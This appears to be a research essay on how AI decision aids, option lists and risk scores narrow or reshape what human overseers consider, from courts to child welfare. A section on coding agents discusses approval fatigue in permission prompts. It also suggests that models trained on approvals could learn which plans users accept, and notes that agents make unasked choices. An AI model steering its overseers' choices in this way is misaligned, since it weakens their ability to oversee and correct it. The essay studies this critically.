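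Schaeffer and colleagues use a measure that captures this, the effective number of ideas. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that contain idea $i$, the effective number is

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The officer's list has an effective number of 3, because its three ideas are equally common, while the software's list has only 1.9. The measure isn't ideal for option lists, since a single cyberattack plan may be enough to make an overseer consider the idea. But it shows how little variety the eight similar plans add.

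Schaeffer and colleagues tried to get more variety out of a model by rewording their requests, for example by telling it that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The answers then differed much more by several mathematical measures of similarity, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to at most 3.99, an increase that could have been due to chance. Much of the extra variety may have been in the wording rather than the ideas.

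Zhang and colleagues had more success by asking for several answers at once, each with a probability. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. Their measure also compares the meanings of whole texts, so it doesn't directly count ideas.

### One person's list and everyone's lists

The Hivemind experiment collected one answer per request. A person can ask for five options at once, and the model will usually avoid repeating itself within the list. Repetition across separate conversations then means that many people receive the same list.

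Suppose 100 cities want to reduce traffic deaths. Without AI, each city's staff thinks of two measures, and together the cities come up with 40 different ones. With AI, every city gets the same five good suggestions. Each city's list is longer, but the number of different measures considered across all the cities falls from 40 to five. If the best measure is among the 35 that disappeared, no city will try it, so none can learn from the result.

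Experiments on creative work have found that AI ideas can improve each person's work while making the group's work less varied. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Readers rated stories from the five-idea group as 8.1% more novel than stories by people who worked alone. But the stories written with access to AI ideas were more similar to one another.

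Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found something similar in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (2024). Their 36 participants brainstormed with ChatGPT and with a deck of cards containing cryptic creative prompts. People produced more ideas with ChatGPT, and more detailed ones, but different people's ideas were more alike than with the cards. Participants had a tool in both cases, so the similarity wasn't simply a result of using one.

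AI can also make an individual's ideas less varied. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people sketched designs with help from an AI image generator or Google Image Search, or with no help. The AI group's designs were less varied and less original, and people often copied elements of the generated images.

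Other studies found more variety. Al-Refai and colleagues also describe a university design course in which groups of students wrote down ideas and built on each other's. When Shaer and colleagues added language models to this exercise, the groups produced more ideas and considered a broader range of solutions. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze and colleagues had more than 800 people suggest unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing ideas from earlier participants, from ChatGPT, or from both. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more diverse, although individual ideas were no more creative. Diversity did not increase when only a few examples came from ChatGPT.

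The results probably differ partly because the AI's ideas reached people in different ways. Ashkinaze and colleagues mixed them into a stream of human ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser let writers use them as starting points. A decision aid that presents a finished list of options is more like the second case. However, none of these studies involved officials or commanders, and people writing a story have no reason to search for the one option that works.

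There is less evidence on practical advice. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models rank AI-related options above other plausible ones when recommending what to study, which jobs to pursue or what to invest in. Such a bias could make advice uniform by pushing everyone who asked in the same direction. Asking for a longer list might not correct it, because the person would get more options in the same skewed order.

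Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that military commanders who rely on the same AI models will lose the variety of thinking that helps them recognize deception and surprise. They don't measure this loss, but an opponent would have an incentive to ask the same model for plans, and a more typical plan would be easier to predict.

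Uniform lists are much less of a problem when there is one right answer and the model is good at finding it. A patient with a rare disease wants that disease to be on the doctor's list, and gains nothing from a different list at the next hospital.

### When AI makes the list more complete

A differential diagnosis is a doctor's list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could improve these lists. They recruited 20 clinicians and used 302 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case, and each first wrote a list without help. One then revised their own list with search engines and ordinary medical references, while the other could also use the language model.

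| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, before using the model | 36.1% |
| Clinicians with search | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with the model and search | 51.7% |
| Model alone | 59.1% |

Clinicians who used the model also produced more comprehensive lists. This is strong evidence that a decision aid can widen the range of options people consider, because the researchers recorded clinicians' ideas before they got help and compared the model with another source of help. The model did better alone than clinicians did with its help, so they probably left out some of its correct suggestions rather than copying its list.

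A tendency toward typical answers doesn't prevent this, because what is typical depends on the question. A rare disease is an unusual answer to "What causes a fever?" but may be the most common answer in medical texts for a particular combination of fever, rash and blood results. The model also draws on descriptions of far more diseases than any doctor can remember. It helps less when the case description leaves out the crucial detail, or when nobody has written about the right answer.

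Published cases favor the software in this respect because an editor has already selected the relevant details and each case has a confirmed, often unusual diagnosis. On an ordinary ward, a longer list can also lead to unnecessary tests, which the study's main measure doesn't include.

### The Air Force planning experiments

The US Air Force's 2025 battle-planning experiments compared software with human staff more directly. Teams had to match aircraft and weapons to targets in DASH 2 and produce broader plans in DASH 3, such as how to move aircraft from a damaged base.

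| | Human staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| DASH 3, share of plans judged workable | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Henley wrote in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that the software's plans in DASH 2 were about as accurate as the staff's. She added that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A general involved in the experiment was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), saying that the software's errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Such errors can make a long list misleading because it takes an expert to spot them.

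The results of DASH 3, which Henley also reported, are more impressive, but the comparison has several weaknesses. It sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and the gap would presumably have been smaller against the best human team. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the experiment's director described other disadvantages for the staff. The organizers deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had only two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background documents, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so its software could read it.

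Real wars are also stressful and unfamiliar, so these conditions show where software helps most, even if they are partly unfair. The director said that people under pressure forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best tools retained all of it.

Neither Air Force account measures how different the plans were from each other. DASH 2 produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, but software can list 300 versions of a single idea by combining ten aircraft, three weapons and ten departure times. The director did describe a valuable kind of variety, in which the software explores several approaches for a bomber, each with its own risks and supporting forces. To find out whether the software provides this variety, the Air Force could ask independent experts to group the plans by approach and count the groups.

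One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's output as about "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Staff who revise those plans may add options the software missed, but they may also stop looking for alternatives once a plan needs only small repairs. The published results don't show which happened more often.

### A system that shortens the list on purpose

Most of the evidence above concerns lists that AI shortened or lengthened as a side effect. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* tests a system that shortens the list deliberately, using a computer game in which players fight a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player chooses one burning tile to extinguish, and the fire may spread from the other burning tiles to their neighbors.

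Before the player chooses, an AI agent that has learned the game gives every burning tile a score. The system rescales the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then keeps every tile whose score is close enough to the best one. A parameter, $\varepsilon$, sets how close that is:

$$\text{keep tile } a \text{ if } \; q(a) + W \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here $q(a)$ is the tile's rescaled score and $W$ is a very small random bonus, which the system adds to every score except the best. The player sees the other tiles in faded colors but can't select them. Suppose five tiles are burning, with scores of 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.4 and 0.

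| $\varepsilon$ | Tiles the player can choose |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 |

When $\varepsilon$ is 0, the player can only carry out the agent's first choice, except in rare cases when the random bonus lets in another tile with nearly the same score. At 1, the player has every option and the agent has no influence. In between, the number of options changes from turn to turn even though $\varepsilon$ stays the same. The player gets many options when the agent rates several tiles about equally, and perhaps only one when it rates a single tile far above the rest.

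The designers find the best value of $\varepsilon$ by trial and error. Their algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, has people play several games at the midpoint of each, and compares the average results. It discards any section that does clearly worse, cuts the remaining sections in half and repeats the process with more games. This works because the random bonus guarantees that similar values of $\varepsilon$ produce similar results. Without the bonus, a tiny change in $\varepsilon$ could suddenly add or remove a tile.

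In the experiment, 1,600 people played ten games each, at many different values of $\varepsilon$. At the best value, around 0.1, players earned an average reward 29.65% higher than players who could choose any tile, and 2.31% higher than the agent playing alone. The reward depends mainly on how many tiles catch fire.

Players whose options the agent narrowed did much better than unaided players, but most of the gain came from the agent's skill, since the agent alone did nearly as well. The extra 2.31% over the agent alone is statistically significant, so the players contributed something, perhaps by choosing well among tiles that the agent rated about equally. The agent had access to the state of the whole forest, so the study doesn't show how well the system works when the person has important information that the software lacks, which is one of the main reasons to involve a person.

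A related technique shortens lists of possible answers instead of actions. In conformal prediction, software uses past cases with known answers to decide how many answers it has to list so that the correct one will usually be among them. If the designers accept an error rate of 10%, the list $C(x)$ for a new case $x$ with the correct answer $y$ satisfies

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \geq 0.9$$

This guarantee holds only on average across cases, and only if new cases resemble the old ones. A hospital that used such lists could still miss the right diagnosis far more often for one group of patients. The fire game's system has no equivalent guarantee that the best tile is on the list, because its designers tuned it for the average result.

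Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez tested prediction lists on 2,751 people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024). People who had to choose from the list were more accurate than people who could also choose something else, so the freedom to leave the list caused more errors than it prevented.

### What the fire game has that most decisions lack

These results do not show that overseers in general should have fewer options. The fire game has an undisputed goal, to save as many tiles as possible. A city planning for floods has to weigh lives, homes, costs and fairness, and officials disagree about how much each matters. If the agent's scores reflect one set of priorities, a short list will exclude plans that somebody with different priorities would have chosen.

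The game's list of actions is also complete, because a player can only extinguish burning tiles. In the housing office, setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 would give the caseworker all three buttons but no way to order a boiler repair, because the parameter can only restore options that the system removed, and the schema never included that one.

Finally, the designers could measure the outcome of every game within minutes. They used 400 games to test each value of $\varepsilon$. A housing office that handles 400 such cases a year would need a year to test one value, plus the time to find out which tenants kept their homes. The designers note that they tested only a toy problem, and that high-stakes uses would have to take safety and fairness into account.

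When these conditions do hold, the best value of $\varepsilon$ can't do worse on average than the agent alone or the person alone, because those are roughly the results at 0 and 1. If people know more than the agent, tuning $\varepsilon$ will lead to longer lists. Tuning is therefore a better way to set the length of a list than a designer's guess.

### Agents that write their own menus

AI agents often ask their users to make decisions during long tasks, and the agents write the options. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can present a multiple-choice question with a space for the user to type another answer. It can also write a plan and wait for approval. By default, it asks for permission before many steps, such as running a command that could alter files.

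In a 2026 post about Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. The mode lets software approve some of these requests, and Anthropic introduced it partly because people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention.

The approval rate alone can't show how much attention users paid. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of which are harmful. A careful user rejects those 50 and approves 95%. An inattentive user who rejects 70 requests at random approves 93% but stops only three or four of the harmful ones. To tell these users apart, a developer would have to know which requests were harmful, for example by inserting harmless test requests that look dangerous and counting how many each user rejects.

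In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Many experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of routinely approving each step.

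A permission request concerns one step, which the user mainly has to judge for safety, whereas a menu of approaches affects the direction of the whole task. When Claude Code paused on its own in Anthropic's data, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these pauses), while requests for approval made up 11%. A user who picks the best of three approaches has made a real decision, but may know too little about the problem to think of a fourth.

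The user's position is weaker when the agent presents a single plan. As in the setter model, the plan only has to be better than the fallback, which here is an unfinished task. People often use an agent to avoid working out an alternative themselves. If developers train later models on users' approvals, those models could learn which plans users will accept.

An agent also makes many choices without asking. Suppose a housing office manager asks an agent to build a tool that reduces unpaid rent. The agent asks whether to send reminders by email, text message or letter, and the manager chooses text messages. But the agent has already assumed that the tool should send reminders, and the manager might have preferred one that finds tenants whose benefit payments are late.

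## How a risk score changes what the decision-maker weighs

Some decision aids give the overseer a risk score instead of a list of options. The score is a number or category for how likely a bad outcome is in a given case. A judge who sees a high score can still release the defendant, but the score can change the judge's estimate of the risk and also how much weight the judge gives that risk against other aims, such as liberty.

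Suppose a judge treats detention as a cost of 3, because the defendant loses freedom and perhaps a job, and harm after release as a cost of 10. If $r$ is the judge's estimate of the probability of harm, releasing the defendant costs $10r$ on average. The judge should therefore choose detention when

$$10r > 3, \quad \text{or} \quad r > 0.30$$

Suppose a judge releases a defendant whose risk the judge estimates at 25%, because that is below the judge's threshold for detention. The judge would detain the defendant instead if a risk score raised the estimate to 35%, or if the estimate stayed at 25% but the threshold fell to 20%. The court's records would look the same in both cases. Risk scores are meant to correct estimates, but lowering the threshold makes the court's policy harsher without anyone having decided that liberty should matter less.

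### An experiment with bail and home loans

To tell these effects apart, researchers need to know how risky the decision-maker thinks each case is. But asking people about risk just before they decide may make them pay more attention to it. Green and Chen (2021) avoided this problem by having some people estimate risks and others make decisions about the same cases (*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*).

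The 2,140 participants were US adults without special expertise, recruited online. Of these, 1,040 played judges deciding whether to detain defendants before trial, and 1,100 played government officials deciding on home improvement loans. Participants read short profiles with seven facts about each person, such as age, type of offense and prior arrests. Three-quarters made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people, and the rest estimated the risk for 40 people. In the bail task, this was the risk that the defendant would miss trial or be arrested again, and in the loan task, it was the risk of default.

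Half the participants also saw a score from a model that Green and Chen had trained on past cases. The score gave the risk as a percentage, in steps of ten, but didn't recommend a decision. The instructions explained that risk was only one consideration. Judges also have to protect defendants' liberty, and the government offers these loans to help low-income people who can't get affordable ones from banks.

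The scores made people's estimates more accurate in both tasks. In the loan task, the average estimate of default risk fell from 38.5% to 24.3%. This should have led to more approvals, but the rejection rate stayed about the same, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. In the bail task, the average estimate fell only slightly, from 40.6% to 38.9%, and the detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%.

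Green and Chen used the average estimate for each person as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed. They then modeled how often participants would make the harsher decision at a given level of perceived risk.

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
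| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In the bail task, the score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk, so they detained fewer people who seemed safe and more who seemed dangerous. In the loan task, it made them more cautious at every level of risk.

Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if the scores had changed only people's estimates of risk. Loan rejections would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%, but the scores also changed how participants weighed risk, which brought rejections back up to 23.2%. In the bail task, the change in how participants weighed risk reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants but only 3.0 points for Black defendants, widening the gap between them by 1.9 points.

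Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen scores were less likely than those who hadn't to support basing decisions on risk. So an agency can't rely on asking its staff whether a score has changed their priorities.

### Other explanations for the shift

The experiment's weak point is that Green and Chen never measured the decision-makers' own beliefs. An average can hide wide disagreement. Suppose everyone detains defendants whose risk they put above 50%. Without a score, people's estimates for one defendant are spread evenly between 30% and 90%, so the average is 60% and two-thirds of people choose detention. For another defendant, the estimates are spread evenly between 10% and 70%, so the average is 40% and one-third choose detention. If a score then brings everyone's estimates to 60% for the first defendant and 40% for the second, everyone detains the first and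 releases the second. People appear to have become more sensitive to risk, as they did in the bail task, even though they all still use the 50% threshold.

This explanation is plausible because participants' estimates did move closer to the software's. It doesn't explain the loan task, in which rejections rose at every level of perceived risk. Participants in that task may have had no fixed limit on acceptable risk and rejected the fifth or so of applicants who looked worst. The rejection rate would then stay the same even if they came to believe, after seeing a score, that all the applicants were safer than they had thought.

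Green and Chen reject the idea that the scores influenced decision-makers less than they influenced the people estimating risks. Their reason is that almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell were more likely to be rejected when participants saw the score. But if the score had no effect on decisions, chance alone would make about half of these applicants more likely to be rejected. Applicants whose perceived risk fell further also tended to do better in the decisions, which is better evidence for Green and Chen's view because it shows that the decision-makers were not ignoring the scores.

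The experiment therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that participants' priorities changed. The participants also weren't judges or loan officers, and their answers didn't affect anyone's freedom or home. Green and Chen point to an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made hypothetical sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one. This suggests that professionals respond to scores too, but it doesn't show whether the judges changed their estimates or their priorities.

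### When overruling the software is costly

Decision-makers may also fear the consequences of ignoring a warning. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who chooses between a safe action, such as detention, and a risky one, such as release. In the model, a mistake is worse for the person if it went against the software's recommendation.

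In the earlier example, suppose that releasing someone whom the software has flagged as high-risk adds blame worth 5 if harm follows. The judge now expects release to cost $15r$, and the threshold falls:

$$\frac{3}{10} = 0.30 \quad \longrightarrow \quad \frac{3}{10 + 5} = 0.20$$

The judge's beliefs about the defendant haven't changed. If the judge correctly believes that 100 flagged defendants each have a 25% risk, releasing them all would mean a loss to society of 250, and detaining them all would mean a loss of 300. But with the blame included, the judge's own loss from releasing them would be 375, so the judge detains all 100.

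The blame also keeps the judge from acting on what they know. The software may put a defendant's risk at 40%, while the judge learns in court that the defendant has a new job and a stable home, and estimates the risk at 25%. Human oversight is supposed to add this kind of information, but it no longer affects the outcome.

McLaughlin and Spiess count the cost of detention slightly differently, including it only when the defendant would have been harmless. If $c_D$ is that cost, $c_H$ the cost of harm after release and $b$ the blame, the threshold for a flagged defendant is

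$$r^* = \frac{c_D}{c_D + c_H + b}$$

With losses of 3, 10 and 5, the threshold falls from 0.23 to 0.17. The numbers are lower than in the simpler version, but the effect is the same.

The extra penalty could come from an audit, a supervisor or the press, or it could be psychological. People often feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and they may measure losses from the software's recommendation. The threshold goes back to 0.30 for the next defendant without a flag, so the judge doesn't need to value liberty less in any lasting way.

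The model can also include blame for detaining a harmless person whom the software recommended releasing. If that blame were also worth 5, the threshold for defendants recommended for release would rise to 8/18, or 0.44. The judge would release more people with low scores and detain more with high scores, as participants did in Green and Chen's bail task. In real courts, the two kinds of blame are unlikely to be equal, because a crime after release can make the news, whereas nobody finds out what a detained person would have done.

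However, a score can make judges more lenient if it protects them from blame they already expect. Suppose a judge expects blame worth 5 for any release that ends in harm, and so has a detention threshold of 0.20. If a low score would excuse the mistake, the threshold for people with low scores rises to 0.30.

McLaughlin and Spiess derive two remedies from their model. If people are reluctant to overrule a particular recommendation, the software should give it less often. The software can also withhold a recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, which leaves people free to use what they know. This deprives them of useful information, but in some cases the improvement in their decisions outweighs that loss.

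The model shows what would follow if such costs exist, but does not estimate how large they are. It has some support from real courts. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright's 2023 study of bail decisions, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

### Small effects in courts

Most evidence from courts suggests that risk scores have limited effects. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concludes that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the software, and there is little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse.

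One possible reason is that judges learn little from the tools. The review cites studies of six pretrial tools, whose accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An accuracy of 0.7 means that, given one defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who did neither, the tool will rank the first as riskier 70% of the time. Judges also have information that the software lacks, such as signs of remorse, and care about aims other than preventing crime, such as retribution.

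The review mainly covers the United States and is not based on an exhaustive search for studies. Most of the tools are fairly simple formulas based on criminal history and age. A chatbot that wrote a persuasive paragraph about each defendant might influence judges more.

The best-known randomized trial in a court, held in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which gives separate scores for the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. The judge also received a recommendation based partly on these scores but could ignore it, and so had more freedom than under rules that tie a score to a fixed response. Court staff gave the judge the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the first 1,891 cases.

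| Judge's decision | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise to return | 705 | 705 |
| Cash bail under $1,000 | 132 | 130 |
| Cash bail of $1,000 or more | 106 | 113 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judge released 74.4% of people on a signed promise when given the assessment and 74.8% without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues later analyzed the trial and found that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time, and that the assessment didn't significantly change the judge's error rates.

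A decision that matches the software's advice doesn't mean that the judge followed it, because the judge might have made the same decision anyway. If the judge and the software each independently chose a signed promise for 75% of people, they would still agree in 62.5% of cases.

The average may also hide changes that cancel out. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores. The trial could also easily have missed an effect as small as the 2.4-point fall in detention in Green and Chen's bail task. With about 950 cases in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of about four percentage points in the share of people released on a signed promise.

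Imai and colleagues found that the recommendation in Dane County may have been unnecessarily severe unless the county considered missed court dates and new crimes very harmful. A judge who followed it would therefore have adopted a view about how much those harms matter, as well as a prediction of how likely they were.

Stevenson and Doleac found a clearer influence on felony sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2021). After the state introduced risk scores, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the reason was that judges still aimed to be lenient toward young defendants, which conflicted with the scores. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, but courts traditionally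 consider them less culpable.

### Caseworkers who argued with the score

Child protection agencies use similar scores to decide which reports of abuse and neglect to investigate. Douglas County, Colorado, began a year-long randomized trial of its tool in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

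*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 meetings in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports. Some teams could see the risk score, which they were supposed to look up after their initial discussion. They welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle of the range, which one caseworker called "useless." When a score conflicted with their judgment, they usually explained it away. One team decided against investigating a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.

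Only two decisions changed after a high score, both toward more intervention. In the first, a team had decided not to investigate an unclear allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the second, the team planned no further action on a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, but alerted the colleagues handling that case after seeing a score of 20.

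In another discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision not to investigate "because of the score." McLaughlin and Spiess describe this kind of downside. Such worries may be more common than they appear in the transcripts, since people don't always admit they are afraid of blame. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and they saw the score only after forming an opinion, when it was probably harder to change their minds.

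Caseworkers can have good reasons to depart from a score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child abuse hotline where a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that more experienced hotline workers were better at compensating for such errors. These results show that workers didn't simply replace their own estimates of risk with the software's, but they are weaker evidence on whether the score changed how much weight workers gave to risk.

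### Trials in which scores made a difference

Scores had clearer effects in other counties. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

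The scores may have helped supervisors find the children in most danger. But supervisors who feared blame for ignoring a high score would also have intervened more often in these cases. The fall in later reports is consistent with both explanations, because greater caution could also have prevented some maltreatment. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know how risky the supervisors thought each case was.

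Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, came closer to observing what decision-makers weighed. Their trial in another Colorado county covered 4,681 children. Teams that could see a score investigated about as many children as teams that couldn't, and they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Yet children whose teams could see scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. This reduction falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but a combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also improved.

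The teams seem to have made better choices about which children to investigate when they had the score. The children they decided not to investigate later had fewer hospital visits of this kind, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they visited. This may be because the score summarized the family's history, which left the teams more attention for what had changed. Notes from meetings with a score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to include words about time, such as "prior," "new" and "immediate." Counting words is a crude way to measure attention, but these differences suggest that a score can widen what people consider.

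An earlier version of the study reported that workers with the tool shifted investigations slightly away from children with high scores and toward those with low ones. Grimon and Mills withdrew this finding in the February 2026 version. The original sample had included 544 children whose cases went to overflow groups, which didn't use the tool, and the pattern disappeared when these children were excluded. The earlier result is therefore not evidence that caseworkers resisted the tool.

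The tool's design may explain why workers used it well. They knew it didn't take the current allegation into account, and the county had trained them not to decide on the score alone. State law also required them to investigate some allegations and barred them from investigating others, regardless of the score. These rules limited how far workers could rely on the score instead of answering the question they were given.

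### What unchanged error rates can hide

Studies of risk scores usually count how often decision-makers restrict a harmless person or release someone who then causes harm. These counts measure only how well decisions match risk, so a score could affect how people decide without changing either one.

Suppose a judge has to detain 50 of 100 defendants, each with a 30% risk of causing harm. Half of the defendants care for young children. Without a score, the judge releases the parents and detains everyone else. With a score, the judge stops asking about children and chooses on some basis unrelated to parenthood or risk. The average results are as follows.

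| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people detained | 35 | 35 |
| Released people who cause harm | 15 | 15 |
| Parents of young children detained | 0 | 25 |

The judge has stopped considering an important factor, whether a defendant has children, but the error rates and detention rate are the same. An evaluation would detect the change only if it recorded which defendants had children.

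Two effects of a risk score can also cancel out. Green and Chen's analysis of their loan task suggests that the scores led participants to see applicants as safer but also to accept less risk, so the rejection rate barely moved.

A null result still rules out some effects if the study is large enough. In the blame example, all 100 defendants with a 25% risk went from release to detention. That change would put 75 more harmless people in jail and prevent 25 harmful releases, which would show up in a large trial. The Dane County results therefore make it unlikely that the assessment caused a large, general shift toward detention there. They are compatible with a small shift, with opposite changes for different groups, and with less attention to facts that don't predict risk. The trial also followed only one judge, and others might respond differently.

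Researchers could test more directly for a change in priorities by giving professionals realistic cases, with and without a score, and varying one fact that matters for the decision but not for the risk, such as whether the defendant cares for a child. If that fact has less influence when the score is present, the score has changed what people weigh. To check for changes in beliefs, researchers could ask each participant for a risk estimate after their last decision, so that the question can't affect their choices.

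## Scores that determine which measures are available

A judge who receives a risk score as advice can ignore it, but some agencies use the score to decide which measures their staff can offer. They divide the scores into categories and list the measures available for each. An official who wants a measure from another list has to write a justification or ask a supervisor, and in the strictest systems the software rejects the entry.

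Suppose the housing office from the earlier example scores each tenant's eviction risk from 0 to 100. Tenants below 40 get a letter, those from 40 to 69 get debt advice, and those at 70 or above get a repayment plan. The office then raises the upper cut-off to 80 to save money. If 150 of its 1,000 tenants score between 70 and 79, they lose the repayment plan although their circumstances have not changed. The model's predictions are as accurate as before, so an accuracy audit would not detect the change.

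Requiring a written justification discourages caseworkers from making exceptions. Suppose a caseworker thinks debt advice would be worth 6 points to a tenant and a repayment plan, which needs a justification, would be worth 8. If the caseworker minds writing the justification as much as losing 3 points, the tenant gets debt advice. The requirement stops careless exceptions, but it also stops good ones whose added benefit is smaller than the trouble of justifying them.

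### The US immigration agency's point system

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since January 2013 to help officers decide whether to detain people while their deportation cases continue. Evans and Koulish (2020) made the tool's scoring rules public in *Manipulating Risk* after years of records requests and a lawsuit.

An officer interviews the person, and the software adds criminal and immigration records. It then calculates two scores. In the public safety score, a recent traffic conviction adds two points and a recent robbery conviction adds six. In the flight risk score, ties such as a family or a settled address subtract points. The software sorts each score into low, medium or high, and the combination determines the recommendation. These were the recommendations for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain:

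| Public safety risk | Flight risk | 2013 | 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Detain, with bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain |
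| Medium | High | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Detain, with bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Detain, with bond | Detain | Detain |

"With bond" means the person can leave detention by paying a deposit. A supervisor makes the final decision in every case but must give a written reason for rejecting a recommendation. No reason is required when the tool leaves the decision to the supervisor.

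In January 2014, ICE lowered the maximum score for low public safety risk from four points to three. A person with two recent traffic convictions has four points, and so moved from low to medium risk. If that person's flight risk was low, the tool had previously recommended release but now made no recommendation. The supervisor could still release the person, but no longer had to explain a decision to detain.

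The same update made other recommendations more lenient. For example, it gave more weight to family ties and settled addresses, and recommended release for people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk. ICE wanted to bring the tool closer to what staff were already doing. In February 2013, supervisors had been overriding 25% of recommendations, and ICE predicted in a memo that the new scoring would reduce this number. Evans and Koulish found that ICE had based the changes on supervisors' decisions, not on evidence that people with low scores had gone on to commit crimes. If overrides fall after an update like this, it doesn't mean that supervisors trust the tool more, because the tool was changed to match their decisions.

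ICE also judged the tool by how often its recommendations matched the final decisions. Koulish and Evans call this measure circular in *Punishing with Impunity* (2021). An independent check would have compared the scores with what people did after release.

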